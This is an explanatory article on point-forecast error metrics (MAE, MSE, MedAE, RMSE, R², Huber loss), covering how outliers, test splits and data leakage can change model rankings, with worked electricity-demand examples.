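# Scoring point forecasts with MAE, MSE, MedAE and R², and why model rankings from a single split can mislead

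## Point forecasts, their errors and the held-out test

A point forecast is a single number predicted for a quantity not yet known, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or the price a house will fetch. To judge a forecasting model, analysts compare many of its forecasts with the actual outcomes and reduce the errors to one score. Four especially common scores are mean absolute error (MAE), mean squared error (MSE), median absolute error (MedAE) and R-squared (R²). The first three summarise the size of the errors, while R² compares the squared errors with those of a constant forecast. *Metrics and scoring*, from the documentation of the widely used Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, lists all four among the library's built-in scores for regression, the task of predicting a number. Analysts then rank rival models by score, and a company installs the winner or a paper reports it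 as the state of the art. Often the whole ranking comes from one test on one batch of data.

### Forecast, error and distribution

Each afternoon, a power company forecasts how much electricity a town will use the next day. It forecasts 500 megawatt-hours (MWh) and the town uses 520. The forecast error is the observed value minus the forecast, here +20 MWh, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. Some sources subtract the other way round, including Gneiting (2010), *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, and the demand-forecasting textbook chapter *Error measures*, where a forecast of 10 against a demand of 8 gives an error of +2. The choice doesn't affect the four scores, because each discards the sign.

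One day a storm brings down the lines and the town uses only 150 MWh against a forecast of 500, an error of −350 MWh. A case like this, far from most of the others, is an outlier. The score is the same whether the outlier comes from a real event or a broken meter.

The company's forecaster usually knows more than one number can express. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that tomorrow's demand will be 480 MWh, a 40% chance of 500, a 20% chance of 520, and a 10% chance that a heatwave arrives and pushes it to 700. This assignment of probabilities to possible outcomes is called a predictive distribution. Its mean, the sum of the values weighted by their probabilities, is 518. Its median, the value with at least half of the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it, is 500. The small chance of a heatwave raises the mean but doesn't change the median.

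If her manager just asks for "the forecast", she can honestly give either the mean or the median, which differ by 18 MWh. Gneiting holds that forecasts should be distributions, but he grants that many situations call for a single number, for reasons such as market rules, reporting requirements or tradition. The ambiguity then matters a good deal, because the mean does best under some scores and the median under others.

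### Why a model looks better on the data that shaped it

A forecasting model is a rule that turns inputs (such as the temperature or the day of the week) into a forecast. Fitting the model means adjusting the numbers inside the rule, its parameters, until the errors on a set of known cases are small. The error on these cases, the training data, is not a sound measure of the model's accuracy, because the parameters were adjusted to make it small.

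Shalizi (2016), in *Evaluating Statistical Models*, explains why with one line of algebra. For any setting $\theta$ of the parameters,

$$\text{training error}(\theta) = \text{expected error on new data}(\theta) + \eta_n(\theta),$$

where $\eta_n(\theta)$ is the noise that comes from having only $n$ cases. For a setting fixed in advance, the noise averages out to zero. But fitting searches through all the settings for the one with the smallest sum, and a small sum can come from a good setting or from a lucky one. The search can't separate the two, so the setting it ends on is nearly always somewhat lucky.

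Shalizi's smallest example has twenty points scattered around a line through the origin with a true slope of 5. The slope that minimises MSE on these training points is 4.78, so it fits them better than the true slope does. On new data, the true slope does better. The formula in his code gives it an expected MSE of 1, compared with about 1.02 for the fitted slope.

That loss is trivial because a line through the origin has only one number to adjust. Flexible models fare much worse. In a second example, Shalizi draws twenty points from a parabola plus noise and fits polynomials to them, from degree 0 (a flat line) to degree 9. The training error cannot increase with the degree, because every quadratic is also a cubic whose cubic coefficient is zero, and the same holds for each higher degree. A polynomial of degree 19 would pass through all twenty points and have no training error at all. Shalizi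 then scores the ten fitted curves on 20,000 fresh points from the same source. The quadratic does best, and the higher-degree curves, which had lower training errors, do far worse because they had fitted noise specific to the original twenty points. Statisticians call this overfitting. The flat line and the straight line also do worse than the quadratic, because they are not flexible enough to follow the parabola.

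Errors on the training data are much less informative, so some authors give them a separate name. Hyndman, in *Forecasting in R*, calls them residuals and reserves "forecast error" for errors on data not used to fit the model.

### Training, validation and test data

The remedy is to keep some cases out of the fitting and compute the errors on those. The held-out cases have sampling noise too, but that noise is independent of the fitted parameters, so it is as likely to raise the model's measured error as to lower it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends: modellers may do whatever they like with the training set, and their models are then ranked by performance on the test set.

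Shalizi demonstrates the held-out test on house prices. He divides the data into two halves at random and fits two linear models on the first half, one that predicts an area's median house value from household income and one that also uses the number of rooms. On the first half, their typical errors (the square root of MSE) are about $163,000 and $128,000. That difference isn't evidence for the larger model, because it was bound to fit its training data at least as well as the smaller one. The errors on the second half, about $160,000 and $126,000, are evidence for it. Both models score slightly better on the second half, even though they weren't fitted to it. With so few parameters and so many cases, there was hardly any overfitting, and chance differences between the halves outweighed it.

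Two parts are enough if the modeller fits each model once and stops, but hardly anyone does. A modeller typically tries several versions, with more or fewer inputs or with different hyperparameters (settings chosen before fitting, such as the degree of the polynomial). The lowest held-out error among these versions is partly due to luck, so it tends to understate the error on new data, though less than the training error does. Modellers usually deal with this by adding a third part. They fit each version on the training data (perhaps 60% of the cases), choose between versions on the validation data (20%), and score the final choice on the test data (20%). Some authors, including Shalizi, use "validation" for any held-out data.

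The held-out test gives this protection only as long as nobody changes the model in response to the test score. A Google blog post on machine-learning competitions describes how a team submits a model, sees its score on the public leaderboard, and changes the model accordingly. The model then depends on the held-out data, and the team's score can keep rising while the model's true accuracy does not improve.

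### Splitting at random or by date

Shalizi's division was random, and for unrelated cases this is a good choice, since it gives both halves the same distribution. Daily electricity demand is another matter. A random split may put 14 July into the test data and leave 13 and 15 July, with the same heatwave, in the training data. A model can then score well by filling in the gap between two neighbours. The company will never have that luxury, because when it forecasts tomorrow it doesn't know the day after. Forecasters therefore usually split by date: they fit on everything up to some day and test on what came later. The price is that all the test cases come from one stretch of time, which may be an odd one. (Rolling-origin evaluation, which repeats the test from a series of cut-off dates, eases this.)

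The type of split can change how models rank. *TabReD* (2024) compared random and date-based test splits for several families of models on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns like a spreadsheet. The scores, the gaps between models and the ranking all changed with the split. Gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, did relatively better under random splits. The paper's tentative explanation is leakage, which occurs when information about the test cases gets into the training.

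The later paper *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports that separating training from validation data by date generally gave worse results on such data than separating them at random. A date split puts the most recent cases in the validation set, so the model learns from older ones. The paper examines this lag and bias in the validation set as possible causes. Its finding is compatible with the earlier one because validation data are used to build the model and can be chosen in whatever way produces the best one, whereas test data stand in for the future and so should come from the latest period.

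Even a clean date split can fail for time series foundation models, which developers train once on a huge collection of series and users then apply to new series without refitting. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 such models and identified 401 datasets, of which only 6% had not been used to train any of the models. A well-known dataset of Australian electricity demand was used to pre-train Lag-Llama and Timer, and as supposedly unseen test data for Chronos and TimesFM. Leakage can also be indirect. A model trained on the German stock index through the COVID-19 crash has in effect been trained on the shape of the American crash as well, even if its training data included no American series. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, therefore advises organisations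 to test these models on their own data rather than rely on public leaderboards, though he adds that shared shocks can contaminate any historical series. Data from after pre-training ended avoid both problems.

### What a test score estimates

Suppose the split is sound and the power company's model has an MAE of 19 MWh over 100 test days. The company wants to know the model's average absolute error over all future days, but the MAE measures it only for those 100.

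In symbols, let $g$ be the fitted model, $X$ the inputs for a case, $Y$ the outcome, and $\ell$ the penalty for a forecast, for instance the absolute error. The expected error and the test score are

$$R^*(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(X), Y)\big], \qquad R_{\text{test}}(g) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(g(x_i), y_i),$$

where the expectation runs over every case that the source of the data might produce and the sum runs over the $m$ cases in the test set. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, call the order of models by expected error the oracle ranking. Nobody can observe it. The observable ranking by test score is an estimate of it, made up of estimates that are each right on average and each off by some unknown amount. A model with an expected error of 20 MWh may well score 19 on one set of 100 days and 22 on another, and a rival with an expected error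 of 21 can come out ahead.

All this assumes that the future resembles the test data. Shalizi warns that predicting well when the distribution changes is a much harder and less understood problem, especially where people are involved, because society keeps changing. If half the town buys electric cars next year, the expected error computed for this year's town won't measure how well the model predicts next year, however many test days went into it.

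### A better model or a better method

"Model A beats model B" can mean two things. It may mean that this fitted rule, with these parameters, will forecast better than that one. Or it may mean that the method behind A, applied afresh to other data of the same kind, tends to produce better rules than the method behind B. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, write $\text{Err}_{XY}$ for the expected error of the model fitted to one particular training set $(X, Y)$, and

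$$\text{Err} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Err}_{XY}\big]$$

for its average over all the training sets of the same size that the source might have produced. They remark that a practitioner about to deploy a specific model cares most about the first quantity, and that the second may interest a researcher who compares fitting algorithms.

The better method can produce the worse model. Suppose method A yields models whose expected error averages 20 MWh but ranges from 16 to 24 depending on the training data, while method B reliably yields 21. A is the better method, but if this year's training data gave an A model with an error of 23, the company should install B's model. A single split gives one training set and therefore one fitted model per method, so it is weak evidence about which method is better. Papers still tend to draw conclusions about methods from it. Eve and colleagues point out that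 comparing fitted models may be enough for deployment, but machine learning research is about the algorithms.

A method in this sense includes more than a formula. Eve and colleagues also count the random starting values that many algorithms use, as well as hyperparameter search and all other tuning, provided that the tuning uses only the training data. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) also treats choosing between algorithms as a separate task from scoring or selecting a model. In practice, many teams refit the winner on all their data before using it, so they deploy a model that has never been scored on held-out data.

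### Two choices behind every ranking

Anyone who ranks forecasts has to decide which cases to score and how to combine the errors into one number. People often make the second choice out of habit. Gneiting reviewed the 2008 volumes of leading journals and found that, of 63 papers in *Monthly Weather Review* that scored forecasts, 58 used squared error and 8 used absolute error. In a survey of businesses he cites, 9% of respondents used squared error, 36% absolute error and 44% absolute percentage error, which is the absolute error as a share of the observed value.

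A five-day test shows how the choice of metric and the choice of test period can each change a ranking. Model A misses by 10 MWh every day. Model B misses by 2 MWh on four days and by 40 MWh on the fifth, when a storm hits. B has the lower MAE, 9.6 against 10, but A has the lower MSE, 100 against about 323. If the test period had ended a day earlier, B would have had the lower MAE and MSE.

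## How the four measures are computed and how outliers move them

All four scores start from the same list of forecast errors and differ in how they condense it. Write $y_i$ for the observed value in case $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ for the forecast, $e_i = y_i - \hat{y}_i$ for the error and $n$ for the number of test cases. Then

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |e_i|, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}},$$

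$$\text{MedAE} = \text{median}\big(|e_1|, \dots, |e_n|\big), \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i} e_i^2}{\sum_{i} (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where the constant forecast $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the test observations. To find MedAE, one sorts the error sizes and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if $n$ is even.

The scikit-learn documentation illustrates all four measures with the same four cases. The observations are 3, −0.5, 2 and 7 and the forecasts are 2.5, 0, 2 and 8, so the absolute errors are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 1. MAE is 2/4 = 0.5. MSE is 1.5/4 = 0.375, and its square root is about 0.61. The sorted absolute errors are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so MedAE is 0.5. The squared distances of the observations from their mean sum to 29.19, so R² is 1 − 1.5/29.19, or about 0.949.

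| Measure | Unit, for forecasts in MWh | Range | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | MWh | 0 to ∞ | 0 |
| MSE | MWh² | 0 to ∞ | 0 |
| RMSE | MWh | 0 to ∞ | 0 |
| MedAE | MWh | 0 to ∞ | 0 |
| R² | none | −∞ to 1 | 1 |

The usual reason for taking the square root of MSE is that squared units, such as squared megawatt-hours, are hard to interpret. The root does not change how models rank on a single test set, as Hodson (2022) points out in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*. R² is negative when a model does worse than the constant $\bar{y}$. If all the observations are equal, the denominator is zero and R² has no finite value. By default scikit-learn then substitutes 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for any others.

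Inria's *Regression*, a notebook from an online machine-learning course, predicts house prices in Ames, Iowa. With prices in thousands of dollars, its linear regression has an MSE of 2,065, an R² of 0.687, an MAE of 22.6 and a MedAE of 14.1 on the test set. The model's typical error is therefore about $14,000 as measured by MedAE, $23,000 by MAE and $45,000 by the square root of the MSE.

### How the measures are related

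RMSE is never smaller than MAE. The abstract of *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, a paper on ocean forecasts, gives the exact relation:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{MAE}^2 + \text{Var}(|e|).$$

This is the rule that a variance equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, applied to the error sizes. Since a variance can't be negative, MAE ≤ RMSE, and the two are equal only when every error has the same size. For the Ames houses, the formula gives 2,065 = 511 + 1,554, so the error sizes have a standard deviation of about $39,000 around a mean of $23,000. Because sizes can't fall below zero, a spread that wide means some errors were far larger than the mean.

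RMSE is also at most √n × MAE. Squaring the sum of the absolute errors gives the sum of the squared errors plus cross-products, none of which are negative, so $\sum e_i^2 \le \big(\sum |e_i|\big)^2$. Dividing both sides by n and taking square roots gives the limit. RMSE reaches it when a single case contains all the error.

MedAE has no fixed place in this order. It is usually below MAE, because a few large errors raise the mean but not the median. It can also be above MAE, as with error sizes of 0, 0, 3, 3 and 3, which give a MedAE of 3 and an MAE of 1.8. MedAE can't be more than twice the MAE, since at least half of the errors are as large as the median or larger, but there is no limit to how many times larger than MedAE the MAE can be.

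R² is tied much more tightly to MSE. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $n$ gives

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{Var}(y)},$$

where $\text{Var}(y)$ is the variance of the test observations. Every model tested on the same cases has the same $\text{Var}(y)$, so the model with the lower MSE always has the higher R². A paper that ranks its models by both has ranked them once.

Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, prefer R² to MSE and several other measures. R² and MSE always rank models in the same order on a given test set, but the choice between them matters when the test sets differ. A model with an MSE of 9 has an R² of 0.955 if the observations are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and of 0.82 if they are 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40. The errors can be identical in the two cases, because R² also depends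 on the spread of the observations. For this reason, scikit-learn's documentation warns against comparing R² across datasets.

### Three models with three different winners

Suppose three models forecast five quantities whose observed values are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The variance of these values is 200.

| Model | Error sizes | MAE | MSE | RMSE | MedAE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | **2.4** | 13.6 | 3.69 | 1 | 0.932 |
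| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | **9** | **3** | 3 | **0.955** |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 6, 6 | 2.7 | 14.55 | 3.81 | **0.5** | 0.927 |

A ranks first on MAE, B on MSE and R², and C on MedAE. Last place also depends on the measure. B is last on MAE and MedAE, and C is last on MSE.

The error sizes show why. A has the smallest total error, 12 against 15 and 13.5. The fifth case contributes two-thirds of that total, and after squaring it contributes 64 of A's 68. B has no large errors, so squaring hurts it least. MedAE depends only on the third-smallest of the five errors, and C is almost perfect in three cases.

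Now drop the fifth case. A's MSE falls from 13.6 to 1, B's stays at 9 and C's falls to about 9.19, so A wins on MSE and R² as well as on MAE. One case out of five decided whether A or B was the best model by squared error. (B's R² drops from 0.955 to 0.928, although none of its remaining errors has changed, because the observation of 50 contributed a good deal of the variance.)

The same thing can happen with larger samples. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) constructed a test of 100 cases in which one model is off by 2 every time and another is off by 0.5 in 95 cases and by 30 in the other five. The second model has a slightly lower MAE (1.975 against 2) and a far lower MedAE (0.5 against 2), but its RMSE is more than three times as high (6.73 against 2) and its R² is lower (0.849 against 0.987). The five bad cases make up about 76% of its total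 absolute error and more than 99% of its total squared error.

### What one large error does

If one error in a test set of $n$ cases grows to size $M$ while the others stay fixed, that case contributes $M/n$ to MAE and $M^2/n$ to MSE. Doubling $M$ doubles the contribution to MAE and quadruples the contribution to MSE. RMSE, like MAE, eventually grows in proportion to $M$, but as $M/\sqrt{n}$, so with 100 cases it grows ten times as fast as MAE.

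Suppose the power company's forecasts are off by 20 MWh on each of 99 test days and by 350 MWh on the day the storm brings down the lines.

| | MAE | MSE | RMSE | MedAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary days | 20 | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| 99 ordinary days and the storm | 23.3 | 1,621 | 40.3 | 20 |

The storm, one day in a hundred, raises MAE by a sixth, doubles RMSE, quadruples MSE and leaves MedAE unchanged. It contributes 3.5 of the 23.3 MWh of MAE but 1,225 of the 1,621 MWh² of MSE, about three-quarters of the total. One error outweighs the other 99 combined in the MSE if it is about ten times as large as each of them. In the MAE it would have to be 99 times as large, which here means nearly 2,000 MWh in a town that uses 500.

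In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) found this effect in real data. They used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict one household's electricity consumption from more than two million measurements, and tested it on five separate parts of the data. MAE averaged 0.022 and RMSE 0.040, but RMSE was especially inflated in one part, which they attributed to sharp spikes in consumption. A model's RMSE therefore depends on which part of the data contains the spikes.

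### How many bad cases a measure can stand

Statisticians describe sensitivity to outliers by the breakdown point, the smallest share of cases that can push a measure past any limit if their errors are large enough. For MAE, MSE and RMSE it is one case in $n$, the worst possible value. As an error grows, MAE increases more slowly than MSE, but also without limit.

Outliers can't make MedAE arbitrarily large until they make up about half the cases. With five cases, MedAE is the third-smallest absolute error, so two errors can be of any size. If C's two errors of 6 became errors of 6,000, its MedAE would still be 0.5. If a third error were also very large, the middle value would be one of the large errors, and MedAE would be large too. With 100 cases, MedAE is the average of the 50th and 51st smallest absolute errors, so it can tolerate 49 outliers but not 50, because the 51st smallest error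 would then be an outlier.

Outliers can move MedAE even when they can't raise it without limit. Suppose a model's error sizes in 99 cases are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99, so that MedAE is 50. If the 49 largest errors become huge, MedAE stays at 50. If the 49 smallest become huge instead, MedAE rises to 99, because the middle of the sorted list is now the largest of the 50 unchanged errors. Changing only 49 errors can't raise it above 99.

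The scikit-learn documentation recommends MedAE because it is robust to outliers. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) discusses the percentage version of the measure and counts the same property, insensitivity to large errors, as a disadvantage. If a demand model is accurate to 5 MWh on 183 days of the year and fails completely on the other 182, its MedAE is still no more than 5 MWh, and making those 182 failures less severe might not change the score at all. MedAE measures how well a model does in the better half of its cases, which is useful to know, but it is a poor basis for choosing a model when errors in the other half matter.

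A higher percentile still ignores how large the worst errors are, but it ignores fewer of them. The same paper discusses the 90th percentile of the absolute percentage errors, which Smith and Sincich used in 1992. This measure rises when more than a tenth of the cases have large errors, but the errors in the worst tenth can grow without changing it.

### How one extreme observation can decide R²

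An outlier increases both the model's squared error and the variance that R² divides that error by. R² can therefore be close to 1 even when the model is nearly useless.

Suppose one observation has a very large value $M$ and the model forecasts $cM$, for instance 90% of it. The other $n - 1$ observations and forecasts are of ordinary size. The extreme case has an error of $(1-c)M$, so for large $M$ the sum of squared errors is close to $(1-c)^2M^2$. The mean of the observations is close to $M/n$, and the sum of squared distances from it is therefore close to

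$$M^2 - n\left(\frac{M}{n}\right)^2 = M^2\,\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Dividing one by the other, the $M^2$ cancels, and as $M$ grows

$$R^2 \to 1 - (1-c)^2\,\frac{n}{n-1}.$$

With $c = 0.9$ and $n = 100$ the limit is about 0.99. The other 99 cases don't appear in it.

This can happen with less extreme values too. Suppose a river's level, measured in centimetres from its usual height, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over 99 ordinary days, then reaches 100 in a flood on the hundredth. One model forecasts 0 on every ordinary day, so it has no skill on those days, and 90 on the day of the flood. Its squared errors add up to 99 + 100 = 199, the squared distances from the mean add up to 9,999, and R² is 0.98. A second model is exactly right on all 99 ordinary days but forecasts 0 for the flood. Its squared errors add up to 10,000, and its R² is just below zero.

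This verdict may be right, since people who live by the river would much rather have the first model. But someone who reads "R² = 0.98" and assumes that the model tracks the river from day to day is mistaken, and only a plot of the forecasts against the observations would reveal the mistake.

### The dispute over MAE and RMSE

Whether to use absolute or squared errors is one of the oldest questions in statistics. Hodson traces it from Boscovich in 1757 through Gauss and Laplace to 1920, when Ronald Fisher showed that squared error is theoretically optimal for errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Fisher let the astronomer Arthur Eddington state in a footnote that absolute errors often gave better results in practice, because real observations usually include some outliers.

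Willmott and Matsuura (2005) revived the argument in climate science. In *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, they called RMSE an inappropriate and misinterpreted measure of average error. They objected that it mixes the average size of the errors, the variability of those sizes, and the square root of the number of cases. They used hypothetical sets of four errors, each with an MAE of 2, whose RMSE ran from 2 to 4. We can reconstruct the two extremes from the bounds above. Errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give an RMSE of 2, and errors of 0, 0, 0 and 8 give 4.

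In 2017 the two authors and Scott Robeson restated the case in the geoscience magazine Eos. They had estimated monthly rainfall at weather stations across South America from the surrounding stations, and plotted each station's RMSE against its MAE. The points scattered widely above the line where RMSE equals MAE, so stations with the same MAE could have quite different RMSEs. RMSE can also rise while MAE falls. They concluded that RMSE "erratically" overestimates average error, and that the RMSEs in climate assessments probably lead readers to think the models are less accurate than they are. They recommend reporting MAE together with the sample size.

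Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, had already replied to the earlier papers. They wrote that the four-error example proves only that RMSE isn't MAE. The example can also be reversed, since errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2 and errors of 0, 0, 0 and 4 both have an RMSE of 2, while their MAEs are 2 and 1. This argument seems right, and it applies equally to the later charge that RMSE overestimates the average error size, because that is true only if RMSE was meant to estimate it.

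The point about the number of cases is weaker than it sounds, because the upper limit of RMSE, √n × MAE, grows with $n$, but RMSE itself need not. When Chai and Draxler drew random errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, RMSE settled at 1.00 and MAE at 0.80, and both stayed there up to a million cases. With only four cases, RMSE ranged from 0.65 to 1.48 over five draws, but this variation was noise rather than a trend. The *Eos* article makes the stronger argument that a larger region or a longer period is likely to include more outliers.

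Chai and Draxler defend RMSE by arguing that model errors are likely to be roughly normal. For unbiased normal errors, RMSE estimates the standard deviation, which describes the whole distribution. MAE could also be used to estimate it, since for such errors MAE is 0.80 times the standard deviation, but this would take about 14% more cases to be equally precise. They add that squares are easier than absolute values to handle in calculus, that penalising large errors heavily has worked well when fitting weather models to observations, and that RMSE usually shows differences between models more clearly. They also point out that RMSE satisfies the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Willmott and Matsuura had said that measures based on squares violate it, which is true of MSE but not of RMSE.

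The ratio of RMSE to MAE is a quick check on whether forecast errors are normal. For unbiased normal errors it is about 1.25, and a constant bias only lowers it. Chai and Draxler mention an earlier study of nitrogen dioxide forecasts, by Chai and others, in which the ratio ranged from 1.63 to 2.29. It is 2.0 for the Ames houses. The averages that Liu and colleagues report give ratios of about 1.5 for California house prices and 1.9 for the household's electricity. None of these sets of errors looks like a sample from one normal distribution. Either the tails are too heavy or some cases are much harder to forecast than others, and Eddington's footnote applies either way.

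Hodson tries to settle the matter with probability theory. Suppose the errors are independent and all come from the same distribution, and ask under which model the observed data would have been most probable. If the distribution is normal, the probability density of an error is proportional to $\exp(-e^2/2\sigma^2)$. Multiplying the densities of all the cases and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log L = \text{constant} - n\log\sigma - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i} e_i^2,$$

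so the most likely model is the one with the smallest sum of squares, and therefore the smallest MSE. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, with a density proportional to $\exp(-|e|/b)$. The same steps then lead to the smallest sum of absolute errors, and therefore to MAE. Neither measure is better in itself. Hodson suggests RMSE as a reasonable first choice for quantities that are roughly normal and MAE for quantities such as daily rainfall, which is roughly exponential and tends to produce Laplace-like errors.

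He says Chai and Draxler were wrong to suggest that MAE suits errors spread evenly over a range. He agrees with Willmott and Matsuura that MAE is more robust, but notes that other measures are more robust still, such as the median absolute deviation, a close relative of MedAE. That measure is less precise when the errors are normal. For errors that are neither normal nor Laplace, he recommends improving the model, transforming the data (for instance, by taking logarithms of river flows), or specifying a more realistic error distribution.

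Hodson's argument answers the question of which model best explains the data. A company choosing a forecast may have another question in mind, namely which model will cost it the least. If every megawatt-hour of error costs the same, absolute error matches its losses whatever the distribution of the errors, and if one error of 100 MWh does far more damage than ten of 10, squared error comes closer. (The choice also affects whether the best forecast is the mean or the median, which the next section takes up.)

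The dispute matters less for rankings when the models resemble one another. If two models' error distributions have the same shape and differ only in scale, the ratio of their MAEs equals the ratio of their RMSEs, and with enough cases both measures rank the models the same way. Chai and Draxler make a similar point about variants of a single model. The rankings can differ when one model makes many small errors and another makes a few large ones, as with A and B above.

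Chai and Draxler recommend reporting several measures, and Baygin and colleagues want MAE and RMSE reported together with a plot of the errors. Hodson is warier of reporting both, because they overlap and readers don't know how to weigh them. The pair is useful for describing one model's errors, since the gap between them shows how much the error sizes vary. Using both to choose between models is risky unless the analyst has said beforehand which one decides.

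### A compromise from weather forecasting

The Australian Bureau of Meteorology found that neither measure matched what it wanted from temperature forecasts. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) reports that a team there had two preferences, based on anecdotal evidence of how the public reacts to errors. The team preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, because people hardly notice a degree. It also preferred an error of 9°C followed by a perfect forecast to an error of 8°C followed by one of 4°C, because a 9°C error is hardly more embarrassing than an 8°C one.

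MAE gets the first comparison wrong. It gives the five small errors a score of 1 and the single error of 4°C a score of 0.8. MSE gets the second wrong, with 40.5 for the pair that the Bureau prefers and 40 for the other. The team settled on Huber loss, which squares small errors and treats large ones linearly:

$$h_a(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 & \text{if } |e| \le a,\\ a|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 & \text{if } |e| > a. \end{cases}$$

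With the threshold $a$ at 3°C, the average losses are 0.5 against 1.5 in the first comparison and 11.25 against 13.5 in the second, so both come out as the Bureau wanted. The amount a huge error adds to the score still has no limit, but it grows in proportion to the error rather than its square. The threshold has to be chosen, and the Bureau sets it separately for each kind of forecast.

### Broken meters and heatwaves

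Suppose the power company forecasts 518 MWh and the meter records 700, giving an error of 182 MWh. If there was a heatwave, the reading is correct and the company had to buy a great deal of electricity at short notice. If the meter was faulty, demand may have been exactly 518 MWh, but the calculated error is the same. Liu and colleagues recommend MAE when extreme deviations are rare anomalies that shouldn't dominate the evaluation, and RMSE when they are dangerous failures. This advice is sensible, but applying it requires finding out which kind of deviation occurred.

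A false reading can reorder the models as well as inflate their scores. Suppose one model forecasts 500 MWh, a rival forecasts 510, and a faulty meter records 5,000. The absolute errors are 4,500 and 4,490. They differ by 10, the gap between the two forecasts, and can never differ by more than that, whatever the meter records. Over 100 test days, this shifts the difference between the models' MAEs by 0.1 MWh. The squared errors differ by 89,900, which shifts the difference between their MSEs by 899 MWh². By comparison, a model that misses by 20 MWh every day has an MSE of only 400 MWh². A single faulty reading can therefore make whichever model happened to forecast slightly more that day rank first on MSE.

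The best remedy is to correct or delete such a reading before computing any scores, using evidence independent of the forecasts, such as a maintenance log or a physical limit on what the cables can carry. Chai and Draxler think it may be justifiable to throw out outliers that are orders of magnitude larger than the other errors, particularly in small samples. But using the size of the error as the test is risky, because a large error may come from a bad forecast rather than a bad reading. If the analyst applies the rule to each model separately, it removes each model's worst failures from that model's score. If nobody can check the readings, MAE or MedAE at least limits the effect of bad ones.

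A heatwave is different because the observation is correct, and that day may be the main reason the company wants a forecast. Deleting it, or scoring with MedAE, favours models that do well when little is at stake. In the three-model example, the fifth case determined whether A or B ranked higher under squared error. If the observation of 50 was a typing mistake, the company should delete it and use A. If it was a real peak and large misses are disproportionately expensive, B is the better choice, even though A was closer on the other four cases.

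## Which forecast each measure rewards

The power company's forecaster thinks demand tomorrow will be 480, 500, 520 or 700 MWh, with probabilities of 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%. Weighting the errors by these probabilities gives the expected scores of the mean and the median as forecasts.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 518 (mean) | **3,876** | 37.2 |
| 500 (median) | 4,200 | **30** |

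The forecaster should report the mean, 518, if her manager scores her by MSE and the median, 500, if he scores her by MAE, even though she knows the same amount about tomorrow in both cases. No other number has a lower expected squared error than 518 or a lower expected absolute error than 500. The same is true of the mean and median of any distribution for which these expected errors are finite.

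### Why the mean and the median

Let $Y$ be the unknown outcome, $\mu$ its mean and $c$ the forecast. Split the error into two parts, $Y - c = (Y - \mu) + (\mu - c)$, and square it. The cross-product averages out to zero because $Y - \mu$ does, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-c)^2\big] = \text{Var}(Y) + (\mu - c)^2.$$

The forecaster can't change the variance, but the second term is zero when she reports the mean and positive otherwise. In the table, reporting 500 instead of 518 raises the MSE by 18² = 324, from 3,876 to 4,200. On a given test set, R² is a rescaled MSE, so it rewards the mean too.

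For absolute error, suppose she raises her forecast by a small amount $\delta$. Her error grows by $\delta$ for every outcome at or below the old forecast and shrinks by $\delta$ for every outcome above it. (This assumes that $\delta$ is too small to carry the forecast past another possible outcome.) The expected absolute error therefore changes by

$$\delta\,\big[P(Y \le c) - P(Y > c)\big].$$

Raising the forecast lowers the expected absolute error as long as less than half of the probability lies at or below the forecast, and increases it once more than half does, so the best forecast is the median. Going from 499 to 500 lowers her expected absolute error by 0.4 MWh, and going from 500 to 501 raises it by 0.4. How far the outcomes are from the median doesn't matter. If a heatwave could bring demand of 7,000 MWh rather than 700, her best forecast would still be 500.

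### Consistent scoring functions

Gneiting puts this in general terms. A scoring function $S(x, y)$ gives the penalty for forecasting $x$ when the outcome is $y$. Let $T(F)$ be some feature of the distribution $F$, such as its mean. The scoring function is consistent for that feature if

$$\mathbb{E}_F\big[S(T(F), Y)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_F\big[S(x, Y)\big]$$

for every forecast $x$ and every distribution $F$ under consideration. It is strictly consistent if no other forecast does equally well. A feature is elicitable if it has at least one strictly consistent scoring function. Someone who wants honest reports of an elicitable feature can then get them by paying forecasters according to that function.

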